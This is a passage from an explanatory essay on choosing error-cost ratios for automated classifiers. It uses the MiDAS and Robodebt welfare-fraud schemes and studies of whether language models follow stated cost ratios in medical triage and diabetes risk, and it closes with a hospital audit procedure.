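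Even so, a ratio anywhere near 5.7:1 is hard to defend. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was usually four times the overpayment, on top of repayment. The state could recover an overpayment without proving fraud, so when it missed a fraud, it lost mainly the penalty and some deterrence. Agency staff apparently leaned the other way, toward an error-cost convention much closer to Blackstone's. A contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive.

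In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Comparing wages with claims may therefore have been a reasonable way to find overpayments, but it was a poor way to find fraud. The US District Court made a similar distinction. It saw no inherent problem with spreading wages evenly to investigate an overpayment, but said that basing a fraud finding on that alone was neither fair nor impartial.

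Investigators were a weak second check because they applied the same rules to much the same evidence. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show how much they helped, since the cases sent to them may have been different already. It is also unclear how many cases a person looked at. The agency's review classed 64% of the unappealed findings as resolved by computer, but the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of all its findings might have been automatic. Appeals were a more independent check, but they resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

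### Robodebt and the missing second check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also relied on simple arithmetic. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains, it spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a longer period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits for the other half, when they had no work. Their income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, even though all their reports were correct.

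The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain the discrepancy. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals don't give a false-positive rate, because some people did owe money when officials recalculated their debts properly.

The government had matched tax and benefit records for years before this. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. A discrepancy was a reason to look further, so many false alarms at that stage would have done little harm.

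Robodebt left most of the checking to the person accused. People had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### When true cases become rarer

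Robodebt also started with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have checked over the same period. The Royal Commission thought the older reviews had probably already found most of the money overpaid in those years. If so, the remaining discrepancies were less likely to involve a large overpayment, and the scheme was checking them less carefully.

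A fall in prevalence can make a good system useless even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Take a system with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, like System A, and give it 10,000 cases:

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Precision | 51% | 9% |
| Cost at 10:1 | 1,400 | 1,040 |
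| Cost of flagging nothing | 10,000 | 1,000 |

At 10% prevalence, about half the flags are correct, and the error cost is 86% lower than if nothing were flagged. At 1% prevalence, the system is slightly worse than having no system, as System A was.

The 10:1 cost ratio can still be right in the new setting, even though the old operating point no longer is. If the system gives calibrated probabilities for the new cases, the deployer can keep the threshold at 9.1%, and the system will flag fewer of them. A cost ratio therefore transfers better than a recall target, which sets no limit on false alarms.

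### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A high cost ratio is easier to justify when someone can quickly correct a false positive. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes a slow correction. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money. This was one of the better outcomes, because he knew about the accusation and contested it.

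Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued over MiDAS, faced a charge of $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She had filed for bankruptcy by the time the agency overturned the fraud finding. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge noted that many of those who objected to the proposed settlement described the shame and hurt of being branded "welfare cheats". Some described suicidal thoughts, and one mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe. In 2026, the court approved a later settlement that includes compensation for people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to.

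When officers investigated before accusing anyone, a false alarm usually took some of their time and perhaps led to a worrying phone call. Once an unexplained discrepancy became a debt without an investigation, a false alarm could do far more harm, including harm that refunds can't undo. The cost of a false positive has to include that harm from the start, so the cost ratio needed to change.

### Reviewers without enough time

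A formal second check can still fail because reviewers have too many cases, as happens with sepsis alerts and card-fraud investigations. In September 2016 Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files officers used to review in a year. If a proper review took two hours, keeping up would have required 1,000 full-time officers.

The scheme's expected savings depended on not hiring more officers. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website. Adding a right to speak to an officer would have helped little without enough officers to answer. A deployer who relies on human review to justify a large number of flags must therefore also account for the reviewers' hours.

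### Who sets the ratio and who bears the errors

In both schemes, the body that chose the rule stood to gain from flags, while false ones mostly harmed other people. The Australian government expected A$1.1 billion in gross savings from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. Every discrepancy that someone managed to explain reduced those savings.

Outside scrutiny should have corrected this. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled officials preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It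 cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

It does little good for a convention to be publicly defensible if the public can't find out what it is. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments make their rules available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit such systems. With the rules and a random sample of outcomes, an outside expert could estimate the implied cost ratio and ask who had approved it.

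Lawsuits can also make someone answer for the errors, but they take years, so the payments compensate some of the victims without correcting the ratio while the system is running. In 2022, Michigan's highest court allowed people to claim damages over MiDAS. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped automatic fraud findings (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), two agency supervisors won because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. In 2026, the Australian court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million it had approved in 2021.

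### Can the designer stay neutral?

Sticking to the science may not free a designer from responsibility for the ratio. Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether scientists can avoid value judgments, and Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The threshold formula F / (F + M) expresses in numbers how the evidence required depends on how bad each mistake would be.

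Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. People use the same hypothesis for different purposes. Jeffrey's example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate a monkey but not a child, so no single verdict would suit both the vet and the doctor.

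Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis. Whoever is right about belief, a version of Rudner's problem remains in machine learning, because someone has to decide how much testing is enough before telling a hospital that a model's probabilities are calibrated.

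Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements also enter earlier, when researchers choose methods and classify evidence. Her main example was research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. A researcher more worried about missing a danger might count the doubtful slides as showing tumours, which would change the estimated risk before anyone set a threshold.

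Rudner's argument implies that choosing F1 or a 95% recall floor is a value judgement that needs a defence. Jeffrey's reply favours scoring the probabilities and leaving the threshold to the user. Flores and colleagues roughly agree. They argue that accuracy makes sense only when the two errors cost about the same, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-off. Otherwise they would score a model over a range of plausible thresholds. A range from 5% to 20%, for example, covers cost ratios from 19:1 down to 4:1. Someone still has to choose the range, and a patient whose ratio is 50:1 falls outside it. However, agreeing on a range is much easier than agreeing on one number.

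*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to emergency triage, asking a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, for its recommendation. The results also illustrate Douglas's point. Some of the ChatGPT Health vignettes used in the study describe patients who needed urgent attention but not clearly an emergency department. The models' AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.99 when the researchers left these vignettes out, and between 0.88 and 0.94 when they counted them as emergencies and added some textbook cases. The added cases may explain part of the change, but whether a doubtful patient counts as an emergency is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. A hospital that receives only the final probabilities can't easily reverse that judgement.

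Jeffrey's division of labour also requires someone to make the decision. A doctor who sees a probability of 5% can weigh the error costs for that particular patient. When software acts on its own output, as MiDAS did, the designer has already made the decision by setting the rule, so Rudner's argument applies in full.

### A parent, a hospital and an insurer

Even when people agree on the probabilities, they may want different error-cost ratios. Yamin and colleagues say that no set of priorities is universally correct for triage, and that a busy city hospital, an isolated clinic, a worried parent and a public insurer could reasonably disagree. How much such disagreement matters depends on the options available.

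On the clear-cut vignettes, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. The other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-positive rates between 12% and 28%. Suppose a triage service could run at either end of those ranges, and that 100 of every 10,000 users have an emergency. The vignettes contain too few kinds of emergency to predict real performance, but they are enough for an illustration:

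| | Emergencies caught | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48 | 990 |
| Moderate setting (94% and 12%) | 94 | 1,188 |
| Cautious setting (100% and 28%) | 100 | 2,772 |

Moving from ChatGPT Health's results to the moderate setting catches 46 more emergencies but adds 198 needless referrals, or about four for each additional emergency caught. Patients, hospitals and insurers would probably all accept that. Moving from the moderate to the cautious setting catches only six more emergencies and adds 264 needless referrals for each one, and they could easily disagree about whether that is acceptable.

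A parent whose child is sick faces roughly a 0.4% chance of an emergency that the moderate setting would miss, and may gladly spend a night in a waiting room to rule it out. An uninsured parent who would have to pay the whole bill might not. The cautious setting causes 264 needless visits for each extra emergency it catches, so if each needless visit costs an insurer $1,000, the insurer pays $264,000 per extra emergency caught. It might agree to pay that if most of those patients would otherwise die, but not if most would get worse slowly and could safely come in the next day. A crowded hospital has another reason to reject the cautious setting, because 1,584 extra patients would lengthen the wait for people who are seriously ill.

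The insurer has the weakest claim to set the ratio alone, since it pays for needless visits but does not suffer the missed emergencies. The patient has a strong claim when a needless visit mostly takes up their own time and money. When the visit delays care for someone sicker, the hospital has to consider people who are not part of the conversation. One reasonable compromise is to use the moderate setting by default, tell users roughly how many emergencies it misses, and let a worried parent choose the cautious setting when the hospital has room.

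## Telling a model the costs directly

Because language models follow instructions, a parent, a hospital and an insurer who want different cost ratios may be able to use the same model. Each could state in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. This only helps if the model acts on the stated ratio instead of the one it would otherwise use. To check that, researchers need a way to measure the ratio implied by a model's decisions.

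Asking a model for its cost ratio doesn't work well. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four diagnosis tasks to GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. When asked what costs they would use, the models usually overstated how heavily they weighted misses. Their stated costs predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while random guessing among the three options would get about a third right. Costs inferred from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%, although some of that advantage comes from fitting the costs to the same decisions.

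### Inferring the ratio from decisions

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues infer a model's cost ratio as follows:

1. They describe a patient and ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now. The question doesn't mention costs.
2. In a separate query with the same description, they ask for a yes-or-no decision on whether the patient should go to the emergency department.
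3. They repeat this for many patients and find the threshold probability that best explains the decisions.
4. They convert the threshold p* into a cost ratio, (1 − p*)/p*.

Suppose a model refers every patient whose probability it puts at 15% or more, and none at 8% or less. Its threshold is between 8% and 15%, so its cost ratio is between 5.7:1 and 11.5:1.

Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fit a logistic curve. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the model's odds of referring a patient with probability p are

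log(odds of referral) = M × p − F × (1 − p)

The right side is the expected cost of leaving the patient alone minus the expected cost of referring them. It is zero when p = F/(F + M), which matches the threshold rule. Doubling both M and F makes the curve steeper, as it would be for a model that decides more consistently, but doesn't move the threshold. Priorities can therefore be inferred only from the ratio of M to F.

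The method works only if the stated probability is close to the one the model acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using the same models and the same kinds of diagnosis. If a stated probability captured everything the model had inferred about a patient, knowing the model's decision as well would not help an observer predict the true diagnosis. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the stated probabilities are imperfect. They are still usable, because the decision added little for the stronger models. Knowing it reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama.

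### Eighteen configurations in emergency triage

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to two models from each of three families: Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. They ran every model at three reasoning settings on 1,248 prompts from the ChatGPT Health test, including its added textbook cases. Each configuration decided every case once without stated costs and once at each of seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When the researchers stated costs, they also instructed the model to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

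All the models ranked the clear-cut cases well, with AUCs of at least 0.95, although the emergencies among those cases were versions of only two scenarios.

When the models were not told the costs, their inferred cost ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong weighting of misses. The ratios differed widely between models, and a single model's ratio could change with its reasoning setting. A hospital that turned reasoning down to save money could therefore change the model's cost ratio without knowing it.

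An inferred ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities. These were mostly poorly calibrated, so the same decisions may imply a very different ratio when judged by the true risks. Suppose half the patients to whom a model gives a 10% probability of an emergency actually have one, and the model refers everyone at 10% or above. The inferred ratio is a cautious 9:1, but the model refers only patients whose true risk is at least 50%, as someone with a ratio of 1:1 would.

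Most configurations changed their decisions when the prompt stated a ratio:

| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every setting | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |
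| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Barely moved |

The researchers also tried stating the threshold itself, such as 9% for a ratio of 10:1, and got similar results. The models that barely moved therefore did not reliably apply a threshold even when the prompt supplied one, so converting costs into a threshold was not their only difficulty.

The Claude models fell short of the requested ratio mostly at the extremes. Some of that shortfall could come from the measurement. The threshold is about 1% at 100:1 and about 2% at 50:1, so a difference of one percentage point in the stated probabilities is enough to halve the inferred ratio. Even so, a hospital that asks for 100:1 and gets a much lower ratio will miss more emergencies than it intended.

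### Did ChatGPT Health have the wrong priorities?

Yamin and colleagues attribute many of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed to implicit priorities rather than a lack of medical knowledge. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, ranked the same patients well. When the prompt said that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. When the researchers also counted doubtful cases as emergencies, the share caught rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more needless referrals.

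They caution that the wrong threshold can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-positive rate. The product may not have followed a single consistent rule. They also couldn't test the product itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt or safeguards. Its published decisions most closely matched those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which supports the comparison but doesn't show that the two systems are the same.

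The first caveat considerably weakens their explanation. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. An improvement that adds no false alarms looks more like a gain in consistency than a change in priorities. The question had also changed, because ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency while GPT-5-mini only had to answer yes or no.

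The answer format could explain some of the misses. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. While a model was processing the patient's description, they could tell from its activity whether the case might need emergency care, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Whether the prompt asked for a letter or a free answer made no significant difference. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter.

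Both explanations imply that a model can detect that a case is urgent and still give the wrong answer, but they suggest different remedies. Stating a cost ratio helps if the model has the wrong priorities, but it may not help if the model has trouble matching its assessment to the answer options. The evidence about format is correlational, comes from small models, and is mixed. Free-text answers were 16.7 percentage points more accurate than letter choices for the smaller Gemma model but 10 points less accurate for the larger one.

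### Open-weight models and diabetes risk

In a second study, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that stated costs mostly failed to work as intended. They tested Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The models read short descriptions of 768 women from a public dataset and classified each woman's risk of developing diabetes as HIGH or LOW. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three phrasings. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to HIGH and LOW, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer.

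Their main test compares a mild ratio with an extreme one. If a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should move towards HIGH. If a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss, it should move towards LOW. A model passed with a given phrasing if most patients moved in the right direction both times. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. The table includes those two and some of the failures:

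| Model | How the prompt described a miss | Moved correctly when misses became costlier | Moved correctly when false alarms became costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | "False negative" | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 70B | "Missing a patient" | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 70B | "Missed diagnosis" | 19.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 32B | "False negative" | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 32B | "Missing a patient" | 74.1% | 22.1% |
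| Qwen 32B | "Missed diagnosis" | 0.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 8B | "False negative" | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 7B | "False negative" | 90.9% | 10.7% |

With the "false negative" phrasing, Qwen 7B moved towards HIGH by almost the same amount whichever mistake became costlier. It seems to have reacted to the larger number regardless of which mistake the number described. Qwen 32B passed with that phrasing. But when the prompt compared a missed diagnosis with an unnecessary alert, changing "2-fold" to "20-fold more serious" moved it towards HIGH for only 2 of the 768 women.

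The count of two depends partly on which ratios the test compares. When Liu and colleagues compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, Llama 70B moved in the right direction on average with all three phrasings. Qwen 32B still did so with only one of them.

The models' internal activity contained the necessary information. The researchers could use it to predict who had diabetes with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional classifiers do. They could also use it to tell which mistake the prompt had described as worse. Without stated costs, all four models tended to answer HIGH, flagging 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes and 51% to 72% of those without it.

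### Why the two studies disagree

Reasoning probably explains part of the difference. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed stated ratios when they could reason first and barely responded to them when they couldn't. The 2024 models that Liu and colleagues tested had to answer in one word, and they behaved much like the unresponsive configurations in the triage study. Reasoning isn't always necessary, though, since GPT-5.4 followed the ratios with very little reasoning. Newer or larger models may be better at using costs.

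The tasks also differed. Yamin and colleagues asked for an action and told the model to minimise expected cost, while Liu and colleagues stated the costs and asked whether the patient's risk was high or low. "High risk" can be a claim about probability, which shouldn't change with the cost of a mistake, so it would be reasonable for a model to ignore the costs when asked about risk. But that wouldn't justify answers that shift in the wrong direction when the prompt rewords the same cost.

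The two studies also measured different things. The triage study fitted a threshold to yes-or-no decisions and compared ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The diabetes study looked for shifts between two ratios that both favoured the same side. A model that became cautious whenever misses were worse, regardless of how much worse, would look responsive in the first kind of test but not in the second. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B behaved a little like this. Their results formed two separate clusters, one for each direction of cost, but the clusters were close together. Sensitivity to direction alone can't explain all the triage results, because the best models in that study responded to the size of the ratio as well.

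Other studies give reason to doubt that even stronger models respond reliably to stated costs. Yamin and colleagues found that stating costs in the four diagnosis tasks usually moved a model's inferred ratios the right way, but moved them the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, even when the best policy was to abstain from most of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "penalty-blind". Both findings are consistent with models' poor scores under open rubrics with high penalties.

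Answering a question may be harder in this respect than triage, because the model has to estimate its own chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence. A model that is right half the time but estimates its chance at 95% will still answer, even if it applies the penalty correctly.

### Training models to use stated costs

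Some organisations have to run small models on their own computers, and small models were the ones that ignored stated costs in the triage study. Yamin and colleagues therefore tested whether they could train six Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to use stated costs. They took ten cases from each of 20 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. They presented each case with five cost ratios and framed the choice in eight ways, such as buying insurance or placing a bet.

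They measured two kinds of failure separately. The first, belief distortion, is a change in the model's stated probability when the prompt adds costs but no new evidence. The second is the share of decisions that contradict the probability the model gives in the same answer. In the dropout example, suppose the model puts the student's risk at 5% before it sees that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If it then raises its estimate to 20%, it has distorted its belief. If it keeps the estimate at 5% but offers support, its decision contradicts its belief, because 5% is below the 9.1% threshold for offering support.

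Both failures lead to the same unnecessary support, but distortion also misleads anyone who reads the probability. If a college applied its own 10:1 ratio to the inflated 20%, it would count the cost of a miss twice, as it might with a model trained on weighted data.

Before training, models that answered directly contradicted their stated probability in between a quarter and a half of their decisions. Adding costs also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation between answers would explain. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5% to 8% for three of the larger models.

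The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the best action given that probability. The examples did not include the actual outcomes, so the training could make decisions more coherent but not more accurate. After training on step-by-step answers, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the framing was familiar. Training on direct answers reduced belief distortion to between 2 and 12 points.

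The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. When the researchers left a whole class of framings out of training, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. Three of the models trained on step-by-step answers did worse on the omitted framings than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason. Unfamiliar wording remains a problem after training, as it was for the untrained models in the diabetes study.

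The researchers also trained models to recognise when a cost was missing, by replacing one or both costs with irrelevant details in half the cases. For the student, the prompt might include the fact that support takes 45 minutes to arrange, but not how bad it is to provide support unnecessarily. The model can't work out a cost ratio from that, so it should give its probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

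| | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Also made the right decision when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models answering directly | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| Trained models answering directly | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two trained models in sequence | 85–99.7% | 88–99% for five of the six models |

Models trained both to notice a missing cost and to make decisions became good at the first task, but they got 12% to 27% of decisions wrong when all the costs were given. The researchers got better results by having one model check for missing costs and pass the complete cases to another trained only on decisions. This approach had the highest overall accuracy for five of the six models, and for the smallest Gemma model it came within two percentage points of a single trained model.

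When the cost ratio never changes, training a model for that ratio may work better than stating it in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained with different fixed penalties for wrong answers learned different levels of caution. These models outperformed a single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in each prompt.

### Faults that a stated ratio leaves in place

Stating the cost ratio in the prompt may be enough to correct the threshold of a model that ranks cases well and applies its probabilities consistently but makes one type of mistake too often. It can't make the model better at telling true cases from harmless ones. In the diabetes study, the information in the models' internal activity supported an AUC of only about 0.83. At that level, catching nearly every woman with diabetes means flagging many without it, whatever cost ratio is in the prompt.

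Stating the cost ratio also doesn't correct inflated confidence. A model that overstates every patient's risk can follow the instruction exactly and still flag too many patients.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show how often this kind of error matters. They tested models that output a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, using six datasets on content moderation, safety and document search. One model, Jev, had a calibration error of 0.03 on a moderation dataset and 0.29 on a document dataset. They also set a limit on the share of unflagged cases that could be true. Using that limit as the threshold would be safe if the scores were calibrated, but simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings.

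A method called Learn Then Test exceeded the limit only 7.8% of the time. It tries thresholds on labelled cases that the developers set aside, and accepts one only if the results would be unlikely for a system that broke the limit. To accept a threshold under a 5% limit with the researchers' settings, it needs at least 45 unflagged cases, none of them true cases. Yamin and colleagues also suggest choosing the threshold from cases that clinicians have reviewed. This can give good decisions even when the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as they rank the cases well. But the probabilities remain wrong, so anyone who later reads "50%" will still be misled.

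An unstable decision rule is harder to fix by prompting. In the triage study, a single threshold reproduced about 80% to 100% of a model's decisions, depending on the configuration, so up to about one decision in five didn't fit a fixed threshold. If a model reacts to the wording of the costs, as Qwen 32B did, a deployer can't be sure that a sentence that worked in testing will still work after someone edits the prompt. The deployer could instead ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. The prompt then leaves out the costs, so they can't distort the probability.

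## Auditing a convention before adopting its metric

Before adopting a system because of a good score, a deployer can check whether the score reflects its own view of the two mistakes. Most of the work is arithmetic on the system's test results:

1. Write down what follows a flag, who checks it and who bears each kind of error.
2. Work out the cost ratio that the metric implies at local prevalence.
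3. Ask the people concerned for their own range of cost ratios.
4. Get the counts of all four outcomes, and compare expected costs across that range with those of flagging everything and flagging nothing.
5. Compare the probabilities the system gave to flagged cases with how often those cases were true.
6. Infer the ratio behind the system's decisions, and test whether it will follow a different one.
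7. Check a random sample of unflagged cases for misses.
8. Set a date for repeating the audit, and list the changes that should bring it forward.

Suppose a hospital wants software to spot patients who are developing a dangerous complication. The hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 100 of them develop the complication. System A would catch 95 of these patients and raise 990 false alarms. System B would catch 60 and raise 50.

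### What follows a flag

In this hospital, a nurse examines every flagged patient, which takes 20 minutes. System A's 1,085 flags would take about 362 hours a year and System B's 110 flags about 37. A false alarm takes the nurse's time, worries the patient and makes someone else wait. A miss delays treatment, and the patient may die. If the software ordered the treatment itself, a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary drug, and the hospital would need a different cost ratio.

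Suppose System A's supplier advertises a balanced accuracy of 0.93, and System B's supplier advertises an accuracy of 0.99. At the hospital's prevalence of 1%, balanced accuracy implies a cost ratio of 99:1 between missed complications and false alarms, while accuracy implies 1:1. On a ward where 5% of patients develop the complication, balanced accuracy would imply 19:1. The hospital has no reason to accept any of these ratios until it has considered what its own should be.

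### Asking people for a cost ratio

Many people find it hard to say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more patient, but they can say which of two results they prefer. Metric elicitation uses such choices to work out how a person weighs false alarms against missed patients.

In *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, Koyejo describes a method by Hiranandani and colleagues. It assumes that a person judges a system by a weighted sum of its results. Once prevalence is fixed, two numbers, such as the counts of true positives and true negatives, determine the four-cell table. The pairs that some system could achieve form a convex region, and any weighted sum is highest on the region's edge. The person therefore chooses the better of two tables from the edge, and the method discards the part of the edge that the choice rules out. This repeats until little of the edge is left.

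The hospital can use a simpler version. Suppose a nurse manager's ratio lies somewhere between 1:1 and 100:1:

| Extra false alarms to catch 10 more patients | Would the manager accept them? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 10:1 to 100:1 |
| 320 | No | 10:1 to 32:1 |
| 180 | No | 10:1 to 18:1 |

Three answers have narrowed a hundredfold range to less than a factor of two. Koyejo adds that the original method tolerates some inconsistent answers. The hospital should still reword the questions and ask again, because people may answer differently when asked about patients missed instead of patients caught.

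The hospital can also compare the answers with its current practice. Yamin and colleagues point out that stroke, sepsis and heart-attack protocols deliberately accept false alarms. If the hospital's stroke team attends 20 patients for every one who has had a stroke, the hospital already treats a missed stroke as at least 19 times as bad as a needless call.

Different people will choose different ratios. Madeyski and colleagues want stakeholders to set the ratio for each literature review, since a scoping review may tolerate missed studies better than a formal systematic review. Flores and colleagues suggest first finding the limits of a plausible range. A threshold is too low if the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would want that much certainty before acting. Suppose patients' representatives choose 50:1. The hospital then has a range of 10:1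 to 50:1, which corresponds to thresholds from 9.1% down to 2.0%. It should record both groups' answers instead of averaging them.

### Recomputing the cost

The hospital now needs the number of true positives, misses, false alarms and true negatives from each supplier. If a supplier gives only recall and the false-positive rate, the hospital can reconstruct the table from the numbers of true and harmless cases in the test. Madeyski and colleagues could do this for four of the 29 screening studies they examined, in addition to the seven that gave full tables. With a false alarm costing 1, the totals are:

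| Cost ratio (FN:FP) | System A | System B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 1,040 | 450 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| 20:1 | 1,090 | 850 | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| 30:1 | 1,140 | 1,250 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 50:1 | 1,240 | 2,050 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

System B is better at the nurse manager's ratio, and System A is better at the patients' ratio. The table shows that to choose between them, the two groups still need to agree only on whether a miss is worse than about 27 false alarms. Flagging everyone is worth considering only if a miss is worse than about 1,800 false alarms.

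The figure of 27 is uncertain. If System A flags everyone System B flags, the figure comes from 35 true cases among A's 975 extra flags. A 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2.6% to 5.0%, which puts the break-even ratio between 19:1 and 38:1. Someone whose ratio is 25:1 can't tell from this test which system is better, and could reasonably choose the one that takes less of the nurses' time.

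The last two columns show whether a system is worse than using none. In the screening benchmark that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, one model found no relevant papers and kept three irrelevant ones. At 10:1 its cost was 1,723, slightly more than the 1,720 for discarding every paper unread.

Some people prefer a score to a total cost. Lombardo and colleagues define weighted accuracy as one minus the ratio of the system's total error cost to the cost of getting every case wrong. In their example, 20% of cases are true and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of about 30%. One that catches 15 of 20 true cases, with 30 false alarms among the other 80, has an accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of about 71%.

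Weighted accuracy ranks systems correctly for the chosen ratio, but its scores can still make a poor system look good. At 10:1, System A scores 90.5%, while flagging nothing scores 90.8%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which expresses the same comparison in true positives. For a threshold t and n cases,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

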